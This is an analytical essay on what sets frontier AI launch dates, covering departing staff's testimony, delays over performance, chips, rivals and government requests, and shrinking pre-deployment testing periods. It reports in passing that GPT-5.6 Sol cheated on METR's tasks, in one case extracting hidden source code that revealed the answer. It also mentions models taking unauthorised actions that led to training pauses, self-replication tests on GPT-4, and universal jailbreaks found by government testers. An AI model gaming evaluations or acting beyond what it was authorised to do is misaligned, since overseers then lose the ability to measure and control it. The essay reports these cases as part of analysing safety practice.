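In July 2026, more than 1,200 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

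Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter and counts its signatures by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. xAI was conspicuously missing. Leike signed as an Anthropic employee. Other signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety systems.

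Some of these people have a say in when models launch, and none had quit in frustration. Micah Carroll, a signatory still employed at OpenAI, expected significantly riskier models every couple of weeks and worried that work to reduce the risks might not keep up. His concern is close to what Saunders and Robinson said.

The statement itself, however, is about the speed of research, and says nothing of launch dates. It also suits executives to say that no company can slow down alone, because it excuses them from trying. By early September, Nolan reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, so the pressure is evidently not irresistible. (Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a different letter in 2026, but TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* shows that it concerned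 military uses of AI.)

### How far to trust people who leave

Most of these departing staff know some of what they report firsthand and have inferred the rest, usually including what they say about launch dates.

| Witness | Post and period | Known at first hand | Inferred or heard from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI, to May 2024 | Arguments with leaders, shortage of chips | That products outranked safety across the company |
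| Saunders | Technical staff, OpenAI, three years to February 2024 | Safety work he saw being rushed | How far the launch date caused it |
| Kokotajlo | AI governance, OpenAI, 2022 to April 2024 | What colleagues were saying | The missing approval in India |
| Toner | Board of directors, OpenAI, to November 2023 | What Altman told the board | Events in India |
| Brundage | Policy and AGI readiness, OpenAI, to October 2024 | The company's policy debates | That concerns now needed overwhelming proof |
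| Campbell | AGI readiness, OpenAI, 2021 to 2024 | The shift towards products | Probably the India test |
| Adler | Safety research, OpenAI, to late 2024 | OpenAI's safety work | Pressure on every company to speed up |
| Robinson | Transparency lead, OpenAI safety team, to October 2026 | Safety reports for 12 launches | How much care the next models need |
| Coxon | Training research, OpenAI then Anthropic, to September 2026 | Colleagues' attitudes at both | Why the companies race |

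These former employees should be taken seriously because they worked inside companies that publish little about their schedules, and many of them were criticising a company whose shares they owned. OpenAI used to make departing staff promise never to disparage it or lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and people seldom risk that much money over a grudge.

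Salib argues that the resignations are themselves evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety. The company had enormous resources and the best models to study, so he says someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic would have no other reason to leave. I think that claim is too strong. Leike could continue his research at Anthropic within weeks, which made leaving much easier than Salib assumed, and the failed attempt to remove Altman had soured relations in ways that had little to do with launches. Sutskever, who left the same team in the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

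Sutskever's optimism is also hard to weigh because the non-disparagement terms were still in force at the time. OpenAI dropped them after they became public that month. Saunders declined to say why he had left when he first announced his resignation, but later the same year he was talking about shipping dates. The terms will have kept some critics quiet, so the silence of other leavers is not an endorsement. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also stop people from describing internal schedules. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to relax such agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. We should therefore expect much of this testimony to be vague, whether or not the witnesses know of specific launches that should have waited.

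Current staff have their own reasons to be careful. Just before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, reportedly safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, objected that OpenAI had not said what kind of information could justify this.

People who are content with how their employer launches models rarely write essays about it. Suppose a company employs 300 people on safety over several years and handles its launches well. If one in thirty leaves with a grievance and talks about it, the public hears from ten critics, about as many as there are in the table. The number of resignations is therefore weak evidence that a company handles launches badly, unless many come from the same team. Sarkari Forms reported Campbell's testimony that about half of her team left rather than take other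 jobs at OpenAI, but OpenAI had just disbanded the team, which would make anyone more likely to leave.

The witnesses aren't independent of one another either, so several may be repeating the same few stories. Campbell worked for Brundage, Leike and Saunders were on the same team, and Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote a joint letter to a California senator about an AI safety bill, according to Fortune (2024).

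Some departing staff also have links to OpenAI's competitors, which could bias their accounts. Leike posted his thread before he joined Anthropic, though he may already have been talking to it. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell was called as a witness by lawyers for Musk, who owns a competitor, xAI. But she told the jury that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which makes her more believable because it didn't help the side that called her. One commenter quoted by 凤凰网 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose their shares and how much they have cashed out. That seems reasonable, because people who still hold shares stand to lose more money if their criticism is heeded than people who have already sold.

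A single employee may also see little of a company's safety work. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". This is a criticism of OpenAI, but it is also a reason to be cautious about its critics' accounts. A researcher two teams away might not know that a launch had been delayed two weeks to fix a safety problem, particularly if nobody outside the launch team had heard the original date.

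I give Saunders's and Robinson's accounts the most weight on launch dates, and treat those of Leike, Brundage and Coxon mainly as evidence about priorities.

### Work that is done but cannot move the date

Robinson's 12 reports and OpenAI's long system cards show that companies do safety work, and critics weaken their case when they suggest otherwise. It is more plausible that staff do the work, often well, but their company never lets the results change the launch date. Suppose that in the invented launch, the tests find a fault that would push the date to week 16. The managers choose whatever partial fix can be ready by week 12 and describe the remaining problem in the system card. They then launch on time with every required document complete, and the safety team has had no effect on the date.

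This can happen without anyone being cynical. OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, which Robinson described in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) as releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. This has some merit, because millions of users will find faults that no test would. But it also means that an unfinished repair is rarely a reason to delay a launch, since the work was always going to continue afterwards. With the burden of proof that Brundage complained about as well, a tester who has a worrying but ambiguous result will nearly always lose the argument.

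The testers would also need someone powerful on their side. Obsolete quotes a former senior employee who called Aleksander Mądry the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI moved Mądry out of its top preparedness job in July 2024. This is one anonymous opinion, and OpenAI maintained in April 2025 that its safety practices were still rigorous. Obsolete also noted that OpenAI released Deep Research, a web research tool, weeks before publishing its safety report, though the tests may well have been finished before the launch.

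A launch that changed because of safety work would refute this position. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, in the same week as Robinson's essay, makes "never" too strong for the company in 2026. But it is little evidence about the launches Saunders saw, all before February 2024.

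## Others say performance, computing capacity and rivals set the date

Others say that companies and their departing critics both overrate the effect of safety work on launch dates, because some other job usually finishes last or something outside the company sets the date. The model may be disappointing, there may be too few chips to run it, or a rival may be about to announce a better one. The week 12 launch in the invented schedule fits this view, since the safety team had finished and everyone was waiting for computers.

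Real launch dates have moved for all of these reasons, or are said to have. The companies have confirmed only some of them.

### Models that weren't good enough

A new flagship model has to beat the company's previous one, and preferably its rivals' models, or few customers will pay for it, so companies don't need a published rule against launching a mediocre model. If a model falls short, engineers change the training data or train for longer, then measure again. They can't know how many rounds this will take, so a performance problem disrupts a schedule much as a safety repair does.

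Meta's Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, is the best-known case from 2025. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Meta first planned to release it at a developer event in April, then in June, and then in "fall or later", because its engineers were struggling to improve it much. Meta didn't comment and had never publicly committed to a date, according to Fortune (2025), so the delay of five months or more is relative to an internal plan. Fortune added that Meta could release the model sooner if it accepted weaker capabilities, so the date depended partly on how capable Meta's managers decided the model had to be, a judgment like the one they make about safety.

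The smaller Llama 4 models were also postponed several times before they came out that April. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) reported that people close to the matter gave The Information two reasons for the delays: the models had done worse than expected on technical benchmarks, and Meta worried about lagging behind OpenAI.

Meta reportedly had the same trouble a year later with a model codenamed Avocado. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* summarises a *New York Times* report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that the launch had slipped from mid-March 2026 to May at the earliest. Avocado beat Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but couldn't match Gemini 3.0. It would presumably have been good enough if Google had not released the newer model, so a rival's launch can delay a model as well as speed it up.

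Google then had a performance problem too. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it didn't. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story from 16 July that cited ten current and former employees, reported that Google was trying to improve the model, especially at coding. Google had updated the training data in late June, with disappointing results. Reuters described the model as months behind schedule, although it was then only two to six weeks late by the only date Google had given publicly.

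On 11 August, IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not been released and that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved it. SemiAnalysis expected Google to fill the gap by promoting Gemini 4 early. If the firm was right, poor performance led Google to cancel the 3.5 Pro launch and publicise Gemini 4 sooner.

Google's spokesperson didn't confirm any of this, but told Reuters that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and "productively engaged with the U.S. government". Both accounts could be true, since a company can test a model with partners while its engineers are still unhappy with it. But they suggest different reasons for the delay.

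### Too few chips

A finished model needs computers to run it, and the more people use it, the more it needs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had wanted to include its $20 subscribers on the same day but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, and would add tens of thousands the following week. The $20 subscribers began to get the model on 5 March. The evidence is about as clear as it gets in these cases, because Altman gave the reason publicly at the time and access widened roughly when the new chips were due.

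The cause of GPT-5's delay is less clear. On 4 April 2025 Altman posted that OpenAI would release two other models first and GPT-5 "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* quotes his three reasons: OpenAI could make the model much better than it had thought, integrating everything smoothly was harder than expected, and it wanted enough capacity for "unprecedented demand". TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* links the last reason to recent outages, which followed a rush of new users trying ChatGPT's image generator.

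OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. Altman had earlier promised it only within "months", so it isn't clear how late it was. We also can't tell which of the three reasons determined the launch date. If the chips were going to be ready in June and the integration in August, more chips would not have made the launch any earlier. Altman didn't mention safety work, which is some evidence that it wasn't the main problem, though "much better" could include repairs to the model's behaviour.

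Safety work uses chips too. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that automated red-teaming took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That work would take about three days on 10,000 A100s, but a month on 1,000. A manager who decides how many chips the testers get can therefore decide whether testing delays the launch, even without cutting any tests.

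### Trouble in the data centre

Infrastructure can also fail earlier, during training. A power cut or a software fault can interrupt the run, and a new type of chip may not work well enough to finish it.

Hardware problems reportedly delayed R2, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in 2025. According to *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors, but the team could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that this was the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May, and that the model was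 still not out on 14 August, at least ten weeks later. The *Financial Times* relied on three people familiar with the matter, not on a statement from DeepSeek. If they were right, the regulators' advice also contributed to the delay.

The evidence about xAI's Grok 5 is weaker. R&D World reported that the model had slipped from a planned launch at the end of 2025. xAI's entry in the August 2026 ranking cited by IT之家 was still Grok 4.5, which suggests a delay of more than seven months. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt (Fortune, 2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which had bought xAI, struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others because of slow links and mismatched chips. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either problem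 could have delayed Grok 5, but neither Musk's post nor the Bloomberg report establishes that it did.

### Launching against a rival

Competition can set a launch date even when the work is on schedule. A company that launches just before a rival's big event gets some of the attention, and one that launches just after a rival's model can stop customers from switching. OpenAI showed GPT-4o to the public on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The timing was probably deliberate, but OpenAI did not give the conference as a reason, and nobody outside the company knows what other date it might have chosen.

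Altman was more open in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model to great excitement. He welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, four days later, but DeepSeek doesn't seem to have changed that date, because Altman had said ten days before this promise that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. In that earlier post he also thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model and said OpenAI was starting the release process. The outside testing, at least, seems to have finished two weeks before the launch, with other work still to do.

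In December 2025, *The Verge* reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 forward from later that month to answer Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI launched it on 11 December, so any change was at most about three weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, replied that the model had been in development for many months. This is probably true, but Gemini 3 could still have affected which week OpenAI launched it.

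### When the government asks a company to wait

In June 2026 the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that officials were worried because the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

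OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June, when it opened the limited preview, and said it did not want such a process to become permanent. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with company executives. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July (Quartz, 2026), 13 days after the preview opened.

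The government's request may not account for all 13 days of the delay. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about how people might misuse the model as a reason for a phased release, and its human red-teaming was due to continue through the preview. Without the request, OpenAI might have launched the model on 26 June or chosen a shorter preview of its own.

Government testing is also safety work, since officials look for a model's dangers before launch. The GPT-5.6 launch is therefore evidence against the claim that safety work never sets a date, but it offers little evidence that OpenAI's own safety work set this one.

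On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It believed the government was responding to a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Reuters reported that the government lifted the curbs in late June, after Anthropic added safeguards. The order came after both models had launched, so it didn't affect their launch dates, but it shows that a company can finish its own safety work and still have its model withdrawn.

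Such checks may become routine. According to Fortune (2026), an executive order signed that June asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. In the invented schedule, the release candidate arrives in week 8, so a full 30-day review would end two days after week 12. The government's review would then set the launch date, because the company's own three weeks of tests would finish more than a week earlier.

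### Which reasons developers confirm

| Model | Reported cause | Who gave it | Did the developer confirm it? | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | Performance | *Wall Street Journal* | No comment | Five months or more |
| Avocado | Performance | Three people, through the *New York Times* | No | At least six weeks |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Performance, mainly coding | Ten current and former employees, through Bloomberg | No | At least six weeks by 11 August |
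| GPT-4.5, $20 tier | Too few chips | Altman | Yes | Six days |
| GPT-5 | Better model, integration, capacity | Altman | Yes | "A few months" |
| R2 | Huawei chips failed in training | Three people, through the *Financial Times* | No | At least ten weeks by 14 August |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request | Axios' source, then OpenAI | Yes | Up to 13 days |

The confirmed reasons for delay all make the developers look fairly good. A chip shortage suggests that demand is high, and a government request suggests that the model is powerful. Altman presented GPT-5's delay as good news about its quality. Nobody in the table confirmed that a model was late because a competitor's was better.

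A company may therefore have reason to describe a performance problem as a safety one. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3% after the Bloomberg report on Gemini. Announcing that the model needed more safety testing might have hurt the share price less, because it would have implied that the model was strong enough to be dangerous, and outsiders could hardly have checked. It might also have pleased regulators and safety-minded recruits. A company short of chips has a similar incentive, since it would rather not tell rivals how little capacity it has, and some people suspected Anthropic of hiding a shortage in this way when it restricted Mythos. Google did not claim a safety delay when it referred to the US government, but it made the reference a week after the release of GPT-5.6, and readers could easily have concluded that safety was the reason.

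Developers also have reasons to blame performance for a delay that safety problems caused. Anthropic lost access to its two best models because officials heard about one jailbreak, so a developer whose safeguards are failing might prefer to say that the model needs more polish. Publicly admitting the failure can alert attackers, and the admission can become evidence in a lawsuit if a later version causes harm. The safety team can also cite it as a precedent the next time it wants a delay.

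Different explanations for a delay can often both be honest. If a model misreports its own work, one executive might say the company wants to improve the model and another that it needs more safety work, and both would be describing the same fix. A company's reasons can also change over time. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice in 2025, first because of a research advance and then for safety tests.

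### What these delays do to safety work

Reported delays over performance or computing capacity show that factors other than safety work can set a launch date, but not that safety work never does. They also can't show that other factors usually set the date, because the press mostly covers famous models that miss a known launch date.

Blaming a delay on performance can also hide the effect of safety tests on the launch date. Suppose the invented model scores badly on coding in week 8 and engineers spend four more weeks training it. The release candidate is ready in week 12, and three weeks of safety tests end in week 15. Reporters would correctly blame performance for the three-week delay, because the original model could have launched in week 12. But after the retraining, the computers are ready before the tests end, so the tests now set the launch date. Halving the tests would bring the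 launch forward by a week and a half, whereas before the retraining it would have made no difference.

A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. If the computers arrive in week 15 instead of week 12, tests that end in week 11 have four weeks to spare. Even the fault that takes five weeks to repair and retest would delay the launch by only one week, to week 16. A company in this position could do a lot of unplanned safety work, and hardly anyone outside would notice.

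Of the three factors, competition is the hardest on safety work because it can shorten a schedule. If the chief executive in the invented schedule promised week 9 to get ahead of a rival's event, the third view agrees with the departing staff's complaint that the date came first, and adds that the rival's event was the reason for it.

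## Does a shorter testing period show that safety gives way to the date?

If companies fit safety work to their launch dates, testing should get shorter as competition grows, and at OpenAI it seems to have. The company spent more than six months preparing GPT-4 for its launch in March 2023. In 2024 it ran its main danger tests on GPT-4o in a week, and in 2025 some testers had only days with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Critics cite these figures as evidence that safety now gives way to the launch date, but the figures measure different things, and even a real cut in testing is weaker evidence than it seems.

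### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published three weeks later, describes "more than 6 months" of work across the company to make the model "safer and more aligned". It also warns that other systems may need longer.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts in August, eventually more than 50, to look for dangers in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity. Staff retrained the model to address what the experts found, built classifiers to catch misuse, and tested again. The finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content.

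Much of this work also made GPT-4 a better product. OpenAI mainly had people rank the model's answers, then trained it to give the kind they preferred. This taught it both to refuse requests for help with crimes and to follow ordinary instructions. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts. Staff also trained it to refuse fewer harmless requests and make fewer things up. On a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from about 30% in an earlier version to about 60%. Even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted to spend months on this work, and OpenAI didn't separate the time it spent on safety from the rest.

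An earlier launch was probably technically possible. Microsoft ran an early GPT-4 for some Bing users in India in 2022, so a version good enough for a search engine existed well before March 2023. It is less clear whether OpenAI had a version it would have wanted to sell by then, or enough chips to offer it widely.

OpenAI also gave a reason for the six months that had little to do with testing. It worried that launching GPT-4 would push other developers to race and lower their safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, but OpenAI launched without the extra wait. If part of the six months was deliberate waiting, concern about safety delayed the launch, but finishing the tests sooner would not have brought it forward.

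### GPT-4o's one week

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* investigation carried by the Sun Journal. Three people told the *Post* that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the framework's tests to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Saunders had also complained of rushed safety work, but he didn't name a model.

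The tests of GPT-4o took one week. An anonymous representative of OpenAI's preparedness team said this was enough time to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

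The representative had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution that might have kept a dangerous model from the public. It also meant that the tests could change which version came out in May, but hardly any result could have changed the launch date.

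GPT-4o's testing extended beyond that week. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen quotes OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers worked on successive versions from early March until late June. They therefore tested for about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it.

The testing after the launch makes more sense because OpenAI had not released the whole product. Held said the company had postponed some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that safety tests had delayed the voice feature until the autumn. So safety work seems to have delayed part of GPT-4o by months, while the model itself launched on time.

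### o3's "just days"

OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April 2025. Less than a week earlier, in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), eight people who worked at the company or tested its models said that testers now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less. The Financial Times article and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also report that people testing GPT-4 had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

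The sources complained about more than the lack of time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that it then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI had also promised to fine-tune models for some tests, training copies on specialist material such as virology to see how dangerous they could become, but it had done this only with older, less capable models.

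OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* records that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and found o3 below the "High" threshold in every category.

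Some outside researchers may have had much longer to test o3. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI showed the model to the public in December 2024 but let only safety researchers apply to use it. That was about four months before the launch, though the version offered to researchers may have differed from the one released.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested o3 and a smaller model for 15 days according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and that the models would probably have performed better with more effort from the testers, which means the tests may have understated how dangerous the models could be.

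### The argument from shorter tests

People usually compare six months of testing and repair on GPT-4 with one week of a particular set of tests on GPT-4o. Comparing the same work on both models gives a different result.

| Model | When outside testing could begin | Late tests on the launch version, or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, about seven months before launch | Internal red-teaming of the launch version, four days before launch |
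| GPT-4o | Early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch | One week of tests for catastrophic risk |
| o3 | December 2024, about four months before launch | Days for some testers, often on checkpoints |

GPT-4 did no better than its successors by the measure in the last column. OpenAI's staff red-teamed the launch version on 10 March 2023 and released it four days later, although they had already tested several similar versions.

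To get from these periods to the conclusion that safety work doesn't affect launch dates, a critic needs four claims:

1. OpenAI gives testers less time than it used to.
2. With less time, the testers are more likely to miss something dangerous.
3. OpenAI cut the time in order to launch sooner.
4. If a company can cut safety work to meet a date, the work does not set the date.

OpenAI's testing periods have probably become shorter, despite what the table shows. Eight people with some knowledge of the testing said so, and the company defended the shorter periods rather than denying them.

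The claim about motive is well supported for GPT-4o, where even the preparedness team's representative described a tight schedule. For o3, it rests on anonymous sources, who said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. OpenAI launched o3 under a framework it had just revised partly because it was releasing models more often, which fits their account. But automating the tests would also shorten testing, even if nobody was in a hurry. The other two claims need more argument.

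### Whether a shorter test is a worse one

Automation could make a week of testing in 2025 much more effective than a week in 2022. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a certain danger, with the same chance of finding it on each day they look. Six months of testing would find it about 95% of the time, and one week only 11% of the time. If automated tools let the testers work ten times as fast, a week would find it 69% of the time. That would close most of the gap between one week and six months, but the testers would still miss the danger nearly a third of the time.

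Automation can make up for a shorter testing period only if the tools can test for the danger in question. Automated tests are good at trying thousands of variations on a known attack. They are probably less good at finding abilities that earlier testing missed, as GPT-4's testers did after two months. Automation also doesn't explain the time OpenAI saved by not running the fine-tuning test on its newer models.

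Developers can also begin testing before a model is finished. OpenAI gives outside testers early checkpoints, and sometimes versions with fewer safeguards, so that they can see the model's underlying capabilities. This works well if the testers leave a wide margin. If they would raise the alarm over a model half as capable as a dangerous one, a slight improvement between the tested version and the final one hardly matters. A month of testing a nearly finished model may well be more useful than three rushed days with the finished one.

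When the margin is small, differences between versions matter. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money or other resources. The centre concluded that the versions it tested could not. But it never tested the version that OpenAI launched, which could work with longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the earlier versions' limitations, and that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version. So GPT-4's testing had the same defect that critics complain about in o3's, although they treat GPT-4 as the model that OpenAI tested properly.

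Small upgrades need less testing than big ones, partly because testers can reuse earlier work. In November 2025 METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, relying partly on its longer study of GPT-5 three months earlier. This defence of shorter testing suits GPT-4o, whose own testers expected it to pass, better than o3, which OpenAI had presented as one of "the next frontier models". The defence is also somewhat circular, because one purpose of the tests is to find out whether an upgrade is small.

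More time doesn't always solve the problem. METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in the summer of 2026 and still couldn't measure its abilities reliably. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. But the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

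| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far beyond its competitors. With a few more weeks, METR could perhaps have rewritten the tasks to make cheating harder, but running the same tasks for an extra week would have achieved little.

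Shorter tests are often worse, but how much worse depends on the kind of danger, how much the model has changed since the last thorough study, and what the testers would have done with the extra time.

### Tests a company can cut and standards it can't

The two sides disagree mainly about whether cutting safety work shows that it doesn't set the launch date. The claim holds for one kind of safety work but not another.

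Suppose a company plans six months of open-ended testing, but its managers would willingly stop after two if a rival launched. The testing can't set the launch date, because the managers can end it whenever they like. It lasts six months because something else, perhaps the product or the chips, isn't ready, or because nobody is in a hurry.

Suppose another company has a test that takes one day and a firm rule that no model launches until it passes. If a model fails and the repair takes four weeks, the launch slips by about four weeks. Someone who looked only at the length of the test would conclude that this company takes safety less seriously than the one that tested for six months.

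A short test can find a problem that deserves a delay. In April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which got past GPT-5.5's protections against hacking misuse on many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly check the final safeguards. OpenAI may have held itself to a fixed standard, but it judged for itself whether it had met that standard and launched without the institute's confirmation.

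OpenAI required a stricter alignment evaluation before using GPT-6 Astra internally. Even if the evaluation took only an afternoon, it could have delayed every later step.

A company can also shorten testing without cutting tests, by paying to finish them sooner. Before GPT-4o's launch, the preparedness team spent weeks on rehearsals so that it could start as soon as the model arrived, and had human evaluators in several cities ready to begin. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Project managers call this "crashing" a task, and they do it when a task threatens the finish date, because speeding up work that has slack doesn't bring that date forward. The spending therefore suggests that the tests were close to determining GPT-4o's launch date, and that OpenAI paid to prevent this. If the team ran every test it would otherwise have run, OpenAI shortened the testing period without sacrificing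 safety.

We don't know that it ran every test, and the team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to study the results. Extra money can't easily give reviewers more time to think. Together with the fallback plan, this makes GPT-4o a fairly clear case in which safety work was not going to change the launch date. The plan is better evidence of that than the one week of testing, because with the same plan in place, two months of tests would have been no more likely to change the date.

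For GPT-4 and o3, there is no comparable account of what OpenAI would have done if a serious fault had turned up in the final week. The advisory group found nothing in o3 that required stronger safeguards, so its launch doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded. The testing period would look the same whether OpenAI had a firm standard that o3 met quickly or no standard that would have stopped the launch.

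### How long outside testers get

The time developers give outside testers is easier to track than their internal work, because both developers and testers often publish dates. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's list. An AI model compiled it from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
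| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
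| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models listed, only GPT-5 comes close. The list is not representative, because many developers don't publish their testing periods. A tester with a week's access may also spend part of it getting the software to work.

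These figures show little downward trend. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later, so OpenAI gave it more time after the *Financial Times* story than before. The shortest periods in the table are Anthropic's, which is a little surprising given the two companies' reputations. But the periods are hard to compare, because the testers also changed from one model to the next and different testers do different work.

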